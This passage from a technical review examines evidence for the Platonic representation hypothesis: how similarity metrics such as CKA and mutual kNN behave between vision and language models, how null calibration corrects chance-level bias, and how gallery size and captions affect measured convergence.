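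The highest score was only 0.16. With k = 10, a picture and its caption therefore share on average 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 if pictures and captions were paired at random. This baseline is too low for a score that takes the best of many pairs of layers, a problem the next section discusses. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a sign of major differences.

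They also tested how far the trend depends on comparing only close neighbours, using a hybrid of mutual kNN and CKA that becomes CKA when k covers the whole set. The upward trend was clear for small k and became less conclusive as k grew. So the evidence for convergence is much stronger for which items the models place close together than for the overall layout of their representations.

If models are converging on an accurate picture of the world, those that are more alike should also do better on other tasks. Huh and colleagues compared language models' similarity to DINOv2 with their scores on HellaSwag, which tests common sense about how a situation continues, and GSM8K, which tests school mathematics. They added newer models for this comparison, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral. HellaSwag scores rose in line with similarity, while GSM8K scores stayed low at first and then climbed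 steeply as similarity increased.

The correlation between language models' similarity to vision models and their test scores adds less support than it seems to. Larger models with more training do better at language modelling, common sense and mathematics. If they are also more similar to vision models, similarity and test scores will rise together even if neither affects the other. To find out whether similarity predicts anything more, researchers would have to compare models of equal size and language-modelling score that differ in their similarity to vision models.

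In another experiment, Huh and colleagues tested whether short captions lower the score. They had a language model summarise very detailed picture descriptions to various lengths. The longer the caption, the higher the similarity between vision and language models. They call the test preliminary, but the result fits their view that two models can match only on information that both have received.

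### Information that only one modality carries

The hypothesis is limited because images and text may not carry the same information. Huh and colleagues ask whether language can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and how a picture could express "I believe in the freedom of speech". Their proof only covers the case where each modality contains all the information about the underlying events. For real data, they suggest a weaker hypothesis, that similarity rises up to a cap set by the information the two inputs share and the capacity of the models.

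Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley who advised three of the paper's four authors, says in Quanta Magazine's report that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain very similar information by design. He says most data in the world doesn't translate so easily, which is why people visit art museums instead of reading the catalogue. Isola, the paper's senior author, replies that scientists look for what is universal, and that the differences between models explain less than what they have in common.

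Isola's answer is reasonable for someone looking for a general law of representation, but answering the question about boundaries also requires looking at the differences. A test limited to things that appear in both pictures and captions will mostly contain things like cats and lorries. A photograph can show the offices of the firm from the opening section but not its ownership, so a vision model may have no way to find the firm's boundary. A high score on captioned pictures would therefore be weak evidence that learners with different senses agree about firms.

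Huh and colleagues also limit the claim to systems that have to do many tasks. A system that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and for a narrow task a shortcut unrelated to the wider world may work best. They add that robotics has not shown the same convergence, partly because robot hardware is expensive and slow, which limits the variety of training data. These limits are sensible, but they make the hypothesis harder to refute, as does the condition about capability in the opening section.

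### Matching without paired data

Mutual kNN requires knowing which caption belongs to which picture. Two studies from 2025 withheld these pairings and tested whether they could be recovered from the arrangement of items alone. If they can, the similarity has practical consequences however one interprets a score of 0.16.

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied text embedding models, which turn a passage into a list of numbers for use in search. They proposed a stronger form of the Platonic hypothesis, in which models with the same objective and modality converge so closely that a computer can learn to translate between them without any matching examples.

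The vec2vec method starts with a million passages encoded by model A and a different million encoded by model B. It trains networks to translate A's lists of numbers into B's format and back, under several conditions. A second network, trained to tell translated lists from real ones, must fail to do so. Translating a list from A to B and back must return roughly the original. The translation must also preserve the distances between passages. No passage appears on both sides, so the method can use only the shape of each collection.

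Jha and colleagues tested each translation by finding which of 8,192 real B lists was closest to it and checking whether that list belonged to the same passage. The table shows how often it did, from the worst pair of models to the best. The first three rows leave out pairs built on the same base network.

| Test | Candidates | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia-based questions and answers, as in training | 8,192 | 82–100% |
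| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Text translated into CLIP's format | 8,192 | 0–35% |
| Text translated out of CLIP's format | 8,192 | 0–72% |

The first row is strong evidence that these models arrange familiar text alike, because without translation the matches were almost never right. But for models built on the same base network, BERT, the untranslated lists already matched at least 99% of the time, presumably because of that shared base.

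The results for medical records are much weaker. Even 1% correct is above chance, since random guessing would be right about once in 8,000 attempts, but a translation that held for all text should not fail so often on specialist records. The method is also fragile. Training is unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts, and for one pair of models, removing the distance condition reduced the share of correct matches from 91% to zero. The CLIP rows report tests on text only, so they don't show that the method can translate between pictures and words.

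Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried to match pictures with words. They averaged a vision model's representations of all the pictures in a class, such as cats, and averaged a language model's representations of several phrases naming the class. For each model, they then made a table of the distances between classes, and searched for the pairing of the two sets of classes that made the tables most alike. For example, if cats are closer to dogs than to aeroplanes in both tables, this helps to identify all three.

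With ten classes there are 3,628,800 possible pairings, few enough for a computer to check them all. The best vision model, a version of DINOv2, reached 80% correct on one set of ten classes and 100% on another. Random pairing would give 10%, and most of the vision models beat that. Since DINOv2 learned from pictures without labels, this is good evidence that the broad layout of everyday categories is similar in pictures and in text.

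The evidence that scaling causes the similarity is weaker. Schnaus and colleagues found that the way a vision model was trained mattered more than its size. With more classes, they first used the correct pairing to select subsets whose distances already agreed well between the vision and language models, then tested whether their method could recover the pairing without being given it. The method was accurate for some subsets of fewer than 40 classes, but accuracy fell as they added classes. CLIP, which had learned from captions, did best for most subset sizes. These results show that well-matched groups of classes exist, but not that a typical group can be matched without knowing the pairing.

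Schnaus and colleagues also checked that similarity falls steadily as they shuffle more of the correct pairs of pictures and words. In a footnote, they report that the results also hold for networks with random weights. Untrained networks can still produce similar outputs for similar inputs, perhaps because some pictures share colours and some captions share words. A drop in similarity after shuffling therefore doesn't show that training produced the similarity.

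## What remains after correcting for chance similarity

A similarity score such as 0.16 means little without the score that two unrelated models would get. Gröger and colleagues found that this chance level can rise with model scale, because larger models usually represent each input with more numbers and have more layers to compare. Maria Brbić, whose laboratory did the work, says in EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) that the team started by asking why a metric should report any similarity between two random, untrained models.

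### Wider representations get higher scores

Linear CKA gives unrelated representations a positive score because it sums squares, which cannot cancel out. Suppose two models each have d neurons, and each neuron's activation on each of n items is an independent random draw with mean 0 and variance 1. The numerator of CKA sums the squared inner products between every neuron of one model and every neuron of the other. Each inner product is a sum of n products of independent numbers, so it averages 0, but its square averages n. There are d² pairs of neurons, so the numerator is about nd².

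The denominator makes the same comparison within each model. In d of the d² pairs, both neurons are the same one, so the inner product is about n and its square about n². In the other pairs the square averages n, as before. The total for one model is about dn² + d²n, or nd(n + d). The denominator is the square root of the product of the two models' totals, so it is also about nd(n + d), and

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd(n + d)) = d / (n + d)

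With 1,024 items, two random models score about 0.43 if their representations have 768 dimensions, a common width for vision models, and about 0.80 if they have 4,096, a common width for language models.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* includes a version of this formula for models of different widths. By that formula, a random "vision model" with 768 neurons would score 0.53, 0.59 and 0.62 against random "language models" with 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 neurons, which would look like convergence on a chart. The same paper compared image networks with magnetic recordings of brain activity in people looking at pictures. The ordinary CKA scores stayed the same when the pictures were shuffled so that a network's response to one picture was paired with a brain's response to another.

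Width also inflates scores when two models are similar. Suppose half the variance of each neuron comes from a component both models share, so that CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited items. With 1,024 items, the same calculation gives about 0.57 at d = 768 and 0.85 at d = 4,096. Gröger and colleagues prove that, in a setting like this one, CKA approaches 1 as the models get wider, however weak the shared component is.

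Neurons in real networks are correlated, so a layer usually behaves as if it had fewer of them, and its chance level is lower than the formula suggests. To check that width still matters in practice, Gröger and colleagues compared vision models of the same family on the same 1,024 pictures. Wider pairs of models could reach higher scores by chance, with a correlation of 0.88 between width and chance score.

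Mutual kNN has much less of this problem. Its chance level, given earlier as k/(n − 1), doesn't depend on d, because a random item has the same probability of being among the k nearest whether the model has 700 neurons or 7,000. For k = 10 and 1,024 items, the chance level is about 0.01. Among measures that cover all the items, Procrustes scores rise with width, but RSA's chance level stays near zero because RSA is a correlation, in which positive and negative deviations cancel.

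### Searching more layers raises the best score

Huh and colleagues kept the highest score from many pairs of layers because nobody knows in advance which layer of a vision model corresponds to which layer of a language model. Even if two models are unrelated, each pair of layers scores a little above or below the chance level, and the highest of many such scores will usually be above it. Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected highest score among M pairs of layers is at most

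μ + Cσ√(log M)

where μ is the chance level of a single pair, σ measures how much scores vary around it, and C is a constant. The bound holds even if the layers are not independent. Neighbouring layers tend to be alike, so searching them adds less than searching unrelated ones.

A model with 12 layers and one with 24 have 288 pairs of layers, while models with 40 and 80 layers have 3,200. If the similarity scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would average about 2.9 standard deviations above chance for the smaller models and 3.6 for the larger ones.

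Searching for the best-matching pair of layers raises the chance level by an amount that depends on the standard deviation of chance scores. For mutual kNN with k = 10 and 1,024 items, the standard deviation is about 0.001 if the items vary independently, so searching 3,200 pairs would raise the chance level from 0.010 to roughly 0.013. Huh and colleagues' highest score of 0.16 is far above both. CKA starts from a much higher chance level, and larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so the biases from width and depth add up. In a simulation with unrelated models of 2 to 128 layers, Gröger and colleagues found that the highest CKA score rose with the number of layers.

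### Null calibration step by step

Null calibration measures the chance level directly instead of deriving it from a formula. For a picture-and-caption comparison, the researcher does the following:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers, with each picture matched to its own caption, and keep the highest. Call it T.
2. Shuffle the captions, so that a picture of a cat might go with a caption about a bridge. Use the same shuffled order for every layer of the language model.
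3. Compute the score for every pair of layers again and keep the new highest, which may come from a different pair of layers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new shuffles, 200 to 500 times in total.
5. Put all the shuffled results and T in order, and find the value 95% of the way up. With 500 shuffles, this is the 476th of the 501 results. Call it τ.
6. Rescale T, so that anything at or below τ becomes 0 and a perfect score stays 1:

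T_cal = max((T − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

Using one shuffle for all layers preserves the real similarity among each model's layers. Shuffling each layer separately would make the layers behave more like independent draws, and the highest chance score would come out too high. Recomputing the maximum also matters, because Gröger and colleagues found that correcting each pair of layers first and then choosing the best one still gave deeper models higher scores.

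In the example where the true CKA was 0.25, the raw scores were 0.57 and 0.85, and the chance levels were 0.43 and 0.80. Rescaling gives (0.57 − 0.43)/(1 − 0.43) and (0.85 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80), both about 0.25, so the narrow and wide models correctly get the same score. In practice, the rescaled scores would be slightly lower because τ is a little above the average chance score.

Shuffling shows only whether matched items produce more similar arrangements than mismatched ones. It can't show that training produced the similarity, and neither can the shuffling test by Schnaus and colleagues.

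Chance similarity can also be corrected by formula, as in the debiased CKA that Kornblith and colleagues recommended. In simulations, Gröger and colleagues' calibrated CKA closely matched it. But Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, found that the popular debiased estimator can give arbitrarily low scores to perfectly similar representations when researchers have only a sample of both the items and the neurons. This is mainly a problem for brain recordings, which cover few of the brain's neurons. A low corrected score is therefore not always good evidence that two systems differ.

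### Results for vision and language models

Gröger and colleagues repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison on 1,024 pictures and their captions, pairing each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models (204 pairs). For each similarity measure, they calculated the correlation between the similarity scores and the language models' ranking by ability to predict text. A correlation near 1 means that the language models that predicted text better were more similar to the vision models.

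| Measure | Pairs of models | Correlation before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 204 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 204 | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 48 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 10 | 204 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 100 | 204 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They tested Procrustes only on the four DINOv2 vision models, because calibrating it takes much more computation.

Calibration cut the trend in CKA and Procrustes by about half or more and left the trend in mutual kNN almost unchanged. Gröger and colleagues conclude that calibrated CKA does not increase systematically with model scale, although a correlation of 0.45 remains. That correlation is weaker evidence of a trend than one would expect from 204 pairs, because the pairs all use the same 12 language models. It also depends on which vision models are compared. On the 48 DINOv2 pairs, the RV coefficient, which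 equals linear CKA on centred data, fell from 0.92 to 0.31.

All 204 pairs of vision and language models scored significantly above chance on both CKA and mutual kNN. So the two kinds of model do have some similarity in their overall arrangement, but the correction leaves less reason to think that this similarity increases as models improve.

Huh and colleagues' main result survives because they chose mutual kNN over CKA. Calibration would lower their highest score from 0.16 to about 0.15. The broader claim that models are converging on the same similarities between all things loses support, as do later studies that relied on uncorrected global scores.

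### The Aristotelian hypothesis

Gröger and colleagues propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with the claim that neural networks trained with different objectives, data and modalities are converging to shared local neighbourhood relationships. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations in his *Categories*. Two models that agree on every distance must also agree on every item's nearest neighbours, but the reverse isn't true. The new hypothesis therefore follows from the old one and is weaker.

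Under this hypothesis, capable models could be like models A and B in the earlier worked example, which agree on each item's nearest neighbour but arrange the categories differently. Comparing ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 pictures is a coarse test of even this agreement, as the next section explains.

Gröger and colleagues used a version of CKA with an adjustable range to test whether models also agree on how far away the neighbours are. At the shortest range, where only very close items affect the score, the calibrated similarity was close to zero. They took this as evidence that models agree on which items are neighbours but not on their distances. This evidence is weak because raw scores at this range were close to 1 for every pair of models, as one would expect if the range was so short that each item counted as similar only to itself, leaving little to compare.

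Gröger and colleagues found the same pattern for video when they compared language models with VideoMAE, a family of models trained on video. Calibrated CKA showed no trend as the language models got larger, while mutual kNN rose, but only for the larger video models. The smaller video models had low similarity to every language model, so the weaker model in a pair may limit how alike the two can be.

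The paper reports whether there is calibrated evidence of convergence, but it does not claim to have proved or disproved convergence, because there is no independent scale of true similarity to check the scores against. Its guarantees also assume that the test items are interchangeable. If the test set contained ten photographs of one cathedral, for example, the researcher would have to keep them together when shuffling. The paper claims only to have found little evidence that the models it tested converge toward a single universal representation, although EPFL suggests more strongly that AI systems do not.

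### Agreement on relations but not on distances

You and colleagues replied in September 2026 that the evidence doesn't show that convergence is local, because mutual kNN differs from CKA both in being local and in ignoring distances. You applied null calibration to your spanning-tree overlap, the global measure from the worked example that ignores link lengths, and tested the same 204 pairs.

Tree overlap ranked the model pairs much as mutual kNN did, with a rank correlation of 0.968. It was above chance for all 204 pairs and generally rose with the size of both models. You et al. concluded that models converge on which items are related across the whole collection, not only within small neighbourhoods.

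They then tested what happens when a shared link counts fully only if the two models also give it the same length. They gave each shared link a weight of

w = exp(−|log a − log b| / τ)

where a and b are its lengths in the two models, each divided by a typical large distance in that model. Here τ is a tolerance, not the threshold from null calibration, and a smaller value demands closer agreement. The table shows how much of the original calibrated score remained on average, with the weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10% added for comparison.

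| Tolerance | Weight if lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour score left | Tree score left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores fell at almost the same rate for neighbours and trees, which supports You and colleagues' view that the main difference is between relations and distances. They got similar results with cosine similarity, with a distance adapted to the local shape of the data, and with videos and their descriptions.

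However, the distances may still have something in common despite a loss of 94% at a tolerance of 0.01, because at this setting a link loses more than 60% of its weight if its lengths differ by only 1%. The neighbour scores are about what one would get if the lengths of shared links differed by around 17% on average. Whether that is good agreement depends on how much neighbours' distances vary. In spaces with many dimensions, even unrelated points can be almost equally far apart, so two models could agree this well by chance.

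You and your colleagues expected the scores to fall and put more weight on whether they still rose with model size. Within each family of language models, the average rank correlation between model size and the neighbour score was 0.91 when distances were ignored, 0.74 at a distance tolerance of 1, and 0.38 at 0.1. For vision models it fell much less, from 0.76 when distances were ignored to 0.71 at 0.1. Larger language models therefore seem to share more neighbours with vision models, but the distances to those neighbours don't seem to match much better. For larger vision models, both the neighbours and the distances may match better.

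At smaller tolerances, down to 0.0001, the correlations were lower still, and even negative for tree overlap and vision models. These results are less informative because less than 0.1% of the neighbour score is left. Even a pair of models with a mutual kNN of 0.16 has only about 1,600 shared neighbours in total, so the remaining weight is equivalent to roughly one shared neighbour. Random variation could easily change the order of the models.

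### Whether global convergence has been ruled out

In *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026), a reply to both papers, Shi, Han and colleagues argue that the studies disagree because they use tests of different strength. Two models can pass a weak test, such as having the same neighbours, and fail a strong one, such as having the same distances. Tests based on neighbour sets and spanning trees can't be ranked by strength, however, because neither determines the other.

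In practice, tree links and nearest-neighbour links overlap a great deal. A minimum spanning tree connects all the items using the shortest total length of links, so it includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the tree links that vision and language models shared. In the earlier example with two cats, two dogs and two lorries, they made up all of them. The correlation of 0.968 is much less surprising than it looks, because tree overlap mostly measures nearest-neighbour overlap again. The remaining shared links were more common than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues did not establish a trend with model size. This weakens the claim that relations converge globally, though You and colleagues had already acknowledged that the individual links in a tree need not be long.

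The other half of the reply defends global convergence against Gröger and colleagues' correction. Because null calibration uses the highest chance score over all layers, it can remove a real trend. Suppose a small language model has one layer with a chance level of 0.2 and a true similarity of 0.25 to a vision model. Its raw score is 0.40, and calibration correctly gives 0.25. A larger model has the same layer, plus another with a chance level of 0.5 and no true similarity. The second layer now determines both the highest raw score and the threshold, which are both about 0.5. Calibration therefore gives 0, although the layer that resembled the vision model hasn't changed.

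Shi and colleagues report that calibration changed the trend in CKA from 0.68 to −0.85 for the LLaMA family, which has only four models in this comparison. They could predict the drop from each model's features separately, so it need not reflect a change in how similar the models are. When they compared fixed layers, either in the middle or at the end, the trend kept its direction after calibration.

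The debiased CKA results above are consistent with this objection. Debiasing already corrects for width, yet a correlation of 0.65 remained. It fell to −0.01 after Gröger and colleagues calibrated the maximum. But the same drop would occur if the remaining trend came from searching more layers in deeper models, which is the bias that calibration is supposed to remove. Comparing fixed layers avoids the search, but it could miss a real match if the corresponding layers are at different depths. Shi and colleagues conclude only that global convergence remains an open question.

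Other researchers now prefer local measures because of the correction. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026), which studies small transformers trained on artificial languages, cites the limited support from CKA and uses neighbour-based measures instead. If Shi and colleagues are right, studies designed this way could miss real global similarity.

Shi and colleagues also offer a possible reason why models might share neighbours but not distances. They analyse a simple model of contrastive learning, in which a system learns to place matching items closer together than mismatched ones. With enough data, two learners with different contrastive objectives agree on the order of the distances but not on their sizes, because each learns a different increasing function of the same relation. For instance, one learner's distances might be the squares of the other's. Preregistered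 tests confirmed the main predictions in the simple model, but several of these predictions failed in trained networks that didn't meet the theorem's assumptions.

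## Whether models agree on fine distinctions as well as broad ones

Mutual kNN still trended upward after calibration, but Huh and colleagues computed it with ten neighbours among 1,024 Wikipedia pictures, and the researchers who re-examined their result mostly did the same. Ten neighbours are about 1% of such a set, and two models can agree on the closest 1% of a small, varied collection while differing on most details. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) made the test stricter by enlarging the collection. Efros, a co-author, doubts that the Wikipedia pairs are typical of real data.

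### Ten neighbours among a thousand pictures or among millions

Suppose one picture in 200 shows a car. A set of 1,024 pictures then has about five cars, so the ten nearest neighbours of any car must include things that aren't cars. A vision model might include a bus and a motorcycle, and a language model might include the captions of the same two pictures, because the set has nothing closer. This agreement would show only that both models place cars near other vehicles. A set of 15 million pictures would have about 75,000 cars, so all ten neighbours could be cars, and the score would then depend on which cars each model places closest.

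Koepke and colleagues illustrate the second case with a vision model that finds a car in the same pose and a language model that finds a caption about the same model of car, whatever its pose. Both are good matches, but they belong to different pictures, so mutual kNN counts them as a disagreement.

To measure this, they kept the same 1,024 pictures and captions as queries and enlarged the gallery, the collection from which the neighbours come. They used up to a million pictures from Wikipedia and up to 15 million from LAION, a collection of captioned pictures from the web, after removing duplicates. The neighbours became closer. With a million pictures instead of 1,024, the average cosine similarity between a picture and its nearest neighbour in DINOv2 rose from 0.80 to 0.91. For captions in the language model OpenLLaMA, it rose from 0.50 to 0.76. The table shows how much the two models'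 neighbours overlapped.

| Items in the gallery | Ten neighbours as a share of the gallery | Score, k = 10 | Score, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1% | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.00007% | 0.008 | 0.001 |

With 1,024 items, a picture and its caption share on average 1.35 of their ten nearest neighbours. With 15 million, there is about one shared neighbour for every twelve pictures. The remaining matches in the larger galleries were mostly near-duplicates that the filter had missed, such as two copies of a photograph cropped a few pixels differently.

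A score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level for 15 million items. Koepke and colleagues put the figure at about 800, which fits a gallery of one million. They reply that identical representations would agree at every granularity, so an overlap of about 1%, however far above chance, indicates partial agreement on broad structure.

The score stayed stable when the number of neighbours, k, grew with the gallery size, n, at k = n/100. With a million pictures, this means comparing each picture's 10,000 nearest neighbours. The models still agreed on roughly what kind of thing each picture showed.

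A falling score would mean little if it fell for every pair of models. As a gallery grows, its items sit closer together, so even small differences between two representations will eventually change which items are nearest. Koepke and colleagues therefore ran the same test on pairs of models that receive the same kind of input. Two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes scored between 0.59 and 0.62 for the single nearest neighbour at every gallery size, and two DINOv2 models scored between 0.35 and 0.45. These scores fell by a factor of two at most, while the score between pictures and text fell by a factor of about 50.

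Models from the same family are likely to agree because they share an architecture and much of their training. But DINOv2 and the vision half of CLIP were trained differently, and their agreement was still much more stable than that between pictures and text, although it started lower. The result held when Koepke and colleagues chose the best layers again for each gallery size, corrected for chance, or switched to larger models and other families. Replacing the Wikipedia captions with detailed descriptions of about 500 words raised the scores but did not stop the decline. Video with text and sound with text showed the same pattern in galleries of up to 100,000 clips.

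### Local agreement can also be coarse

Koepke and colleagues also dispute Gröger and colleagues' conclusion that convergence is local, because they consider ten neighbours among 1,024 items too broad a set to count as local. They argue that the "local" similarity that survived calibration and the "global" similarity that mostly lost its trend both reflect the same overlap between broad categories.

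Their gallery results support the first part of this claim well, but the second part goes further than the evidence. If both measures captured the same overlap, they should show similar trends, yet calibration weakened only the trend in CKA. Something other than granularity must separate the two measures, such as CKA's dependence on distances or the side effects of calibration that Shi and colleagues described.

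The spanning-tree result, that models also agree on relations connecting the whole collection, does not contradict Koepke and colleagues. You and colleagues used "global" to mean how far across the collection the links reach, not how fine the distinctions are. They use two tight, well-separated clusters of k + 1 points each to prove that neighbour links and spanning trees can differ in reach. Every point's k nearest neighbours lie in its own cluster, so no neighbour link crosses the gap, but a spanning tree must have a link that does. The tree therefore adds relations between groups, which are coarser than the relations between neighbours.

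You and colleagues also ran all these tests on about 1,000 items. Tree overlap mostly reflects agreement on nearest neighbours, and that agreement almost vanished in Koepke and colleagues' largest gallery, so tree overlap would probably fall there too. The two findings are compatible if models agree on broad relations across a whole collection but lose that agreement when the items are packed closely together.

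Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, although they set out to show how much the models share. The team includes Isola, a senior author of the Platonic hypothesis. Their method takes pictures and captions without information about which belong together. It groups each collection into 30 clusters, pairs the clusters whose arrangements match best, and then rotates one model's representation onto the other's, refining the match as it goes.

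Their score was the share of candidates that ended up closer to an item than its true partner did. Random matching gives 0.5 and perfect matching gives 0. Averaged over 21 pairs of vision and language models, the method scored 0.154, so about 15% of the candidates were closer than the right one. CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures, scored 0.0006. Broad structure is therefore similar enough to place a picture in the right region of the text space without any examples, though still far from the right caption. Researchers who defend the hypothesis and those who doubt it agree that vision and language models share mostly coarse structure.

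### Whether stronger language models are still getting closer

The trend that Huh and colleagues reported, in which better language models are more similar to vision models, also depends on granularity. In Koepke and colleagues' tests, better language models were clearly closer to DINOv2 when the comparison used each item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items. The trend disappeared with ten neighbours among a million items and returned with 10,000. So among the language models that Huh and colleagues tested, the better ones are closer to vision models only in how they arrange broad groups.

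Koepke and colleagues then checked whether newer language models continue even this coarse trend. They took 19 models from the original study and, for each of several benchmarks, fitted a straight line that predicts similarity to DINOv2 from the benchmark score. They applied the line to 36 newer models and calculated

R² = 1 − Σ(aᵢ − âᵢ)² / Σ(aᵢ − ā)²

where aᵢ is a newer model's actual similarity, âᵢ is the line's prediction, and ā is the average similarity of the newer models. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means that the line does no better than guessing the average every time, and a negative value means that it does worse.

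| Benchmark | What it tests | R² for the 19 original models | R² for the 36 newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | Predicting Wikipedia text | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| ARC Challenge | Science questions | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 | Logical reasoning | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.34 | −1.75 |

On GSM8K, the line's squared errors were 2.75 times those from guessing the average. The newer models scored higher on the benchmark without becoming more similar to DINOv2. However, the lines for MMLU, LogiQA2 and GSM8K explained less than half of the variation among the original models, so their poor predictions aren't surprising. The ARC result is stronger evidence because the original line fitted well.

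The lines also failed for newer models without extra training to follow instructions or to reason, with R² between −1.34 and −5.11 on the four reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. Many newer models get this training, which might pull their representations away from those of vision models, but it does not fully explain the failure. For the models without it, R² was slightly negative even on HellaSwag and Wikitext. Calibrated RSA and CKA gave negative values on all six benchmarks.

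Koepke and colleagues kept the vision models fixed at four sizes of DINOv2, which could limit how similar a language model can get to them. Scaling the vision and language models together might give a different result, but they leave that test to future work.

The captions matter as well. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, using several sets of captions. On the Wikipedia pictures, the correlation between MMLU scores and mutual kNN was 0.46. On CC3M, which has short machine-written captions, it was 0.26 and could easily have been due to chance. On DOCCI, where people wrote long and careful descriptions, it was 0.66 both before and after calibration. Mutual kNN on DOCCI also had a correlation of 0.73 with ARC scores, but it did not correlate significantly with GSM8K scores.

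When Herbst and colleagues had a language model cut the DOCCI captions to a tenth of their length, the correlation with MMLU fell only to 0.59. They conclude that it matters more for captions to be clean and describe what is visible than to be long. They explain the GSM8K result by arguing that MMLU and ARC require knowledge about the world, which pictures also contain, while arithmetic depends on it less.

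These results contradict Koepke and colleagues less directly than they seem to. Herbst and colleagues calculated a single correlation across older and newer models, so it could stay positive even if the newest models had stopped improving. Koepke and colleagues tested whether a line fitted to the older models predicts the newer ones, using the noisier Wikipedia captions. Repeating their test on DOCCI would show whether the plateau comes from the models or from the captions. Both studies of the trend in newer models used about 1,000 items, so neither shows that newer language models are converging with vision models on fine distinctions.

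### Several captions for one picture

The usual test pairs each picture with one caption, though people could describe any picture in many ways and one caption could fit many pictures. Koepke and colleagues tested what happens without this one-to-one pairing, using one dataset with 12 generated pictures for each text prompt and another with 11 generated captions for each photograph. They added the extra pictures or captions a few at a time.

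On the generated data, mutual kNN with k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012 as pictures were added and from 0.110 to 0.008 as captions were added. RSA and CKA hardly changed, with CKA staying between 0.63 and 0.66 as the number of pictures per prompt increased. Mutual kNN also declined on real Wikipedia data, where about a quarter of the pictures have more than one caption.

The drop therefore comes from the measure, not from a change in how the models arrange their representations. If a prompt about a red bicycle has 12 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of any one picture are all among the other 11. The language model has only one entry for that prompt, so that entry's nearest neighbours must be other prompts, and the overlap falls to nearly nothing. Koepke and colleagues treat this as a limitation of mutual kNN and don't count it as evidence against convergence.

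Extra captions can also raise similarity if researchers average them. In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels (2025)*, averaging a language model's representations of several captions for the same picture improved the match with vision models, with the gains levelling off at about ten captions. Averaging several pictures for one caption helped up to about seven pictures. *Dynamic Reflections (2025)* reports a gain of about 60% from using ten captions per video instead of one. Averaging keeps one entry per item and cancels out some of the incidental differences in wording, while adding captions as separate entries crowds the neighbourhoods.

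### How close vision and language models come to the same-modality ceiling

A score of 0.55 between a vision model and a language model is hard to interpret without knowing what two good vision models would score on the same pictures. Koepke and colleagues call the score between two vision models the same-modality ceiling. They measured it on the ImageNet validation set, which has 50 photographs in each of 1,000 classes. They had Gemini, Google's multimodal model, write descriptions of several lengths for every photograph, and calibrated the scores for chance.

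Two vision models from the same family had an RSA score of about 0.95, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 scored about 0.82. Language models given the same captions ordered the distances within a class almost identically, scoring 0.94 to 0.98 even across families. The table shows how close the vision and language models came to the vision ceiling.

| What the score compares | Vision–language score as a share of the vision ceiling |
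|---|---|
| CKA, all pictures | 83–92% |
| RSA, averages of each class | about 84% (0.79 against 0.94 for the weakest vision pair) |
| RSA, pictures within one class | 77–85% |
| RSA, all pictures | 51–58% |

CKA is high because it depends mainly on the largest directions of variation. To find where the agreement lies, Koepke and colleagues kept only the top few principal components of each model and recalculated RSA. For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, RSA peaked at 0.75 with three components and fell to 0.55 as they restored the rest. Those three components account for 80% of the weight in CKA but only about 30% of each model's variance.

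The remaining components contain finer structure rather than noise, and this structure is consistent within each modality but doesn't match the other's. Adding them kept bringing each model's distances closer to those of its full representation, and RSA scores between models of the same modality fell by at most 0.02. The peak came at three components in 23 of the 24 cases that Koepke and colleagues checked across twelve language models.

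Three directions may be enough to lay out broad groups, but Herbst and colleagues found that many more are needed for models to agree on nearest neighbours, which is what mutual kNN measures. On Wikipedia pictures, about 100 dimensions captured most of this similarity between vision and language models, while the full language models have 1,536 to 5,120. Much stronger compression destroyed the similarity.

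Koepke and colleagues say the modalities agree on the coarse layout but organise the fine structure within classes differently. Their results don't fully fit this summary, because the score within classes reaches 77–85% of its ceiling, a much larger share than the score for all pictures reaches. The low score for all pictures also can't come mainly from pairs within a class. With 15 pictures in each of 1,000 classes, only about one pair in a thousand belongs to the same class.

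Most of that low score must come from how individual pictures relate to pictures in other classes. For example, a vision model might place a photograph of a cat on a sofa near photographs of sofas, while a language model places its description near descriptions of other pets. Averaging the pictures in each class removes such differences, which would explain why the class averages agree so much better. The percentages are also relative to different ceilings, so 80% within classes could be easier to reach than 80% elsewhere.

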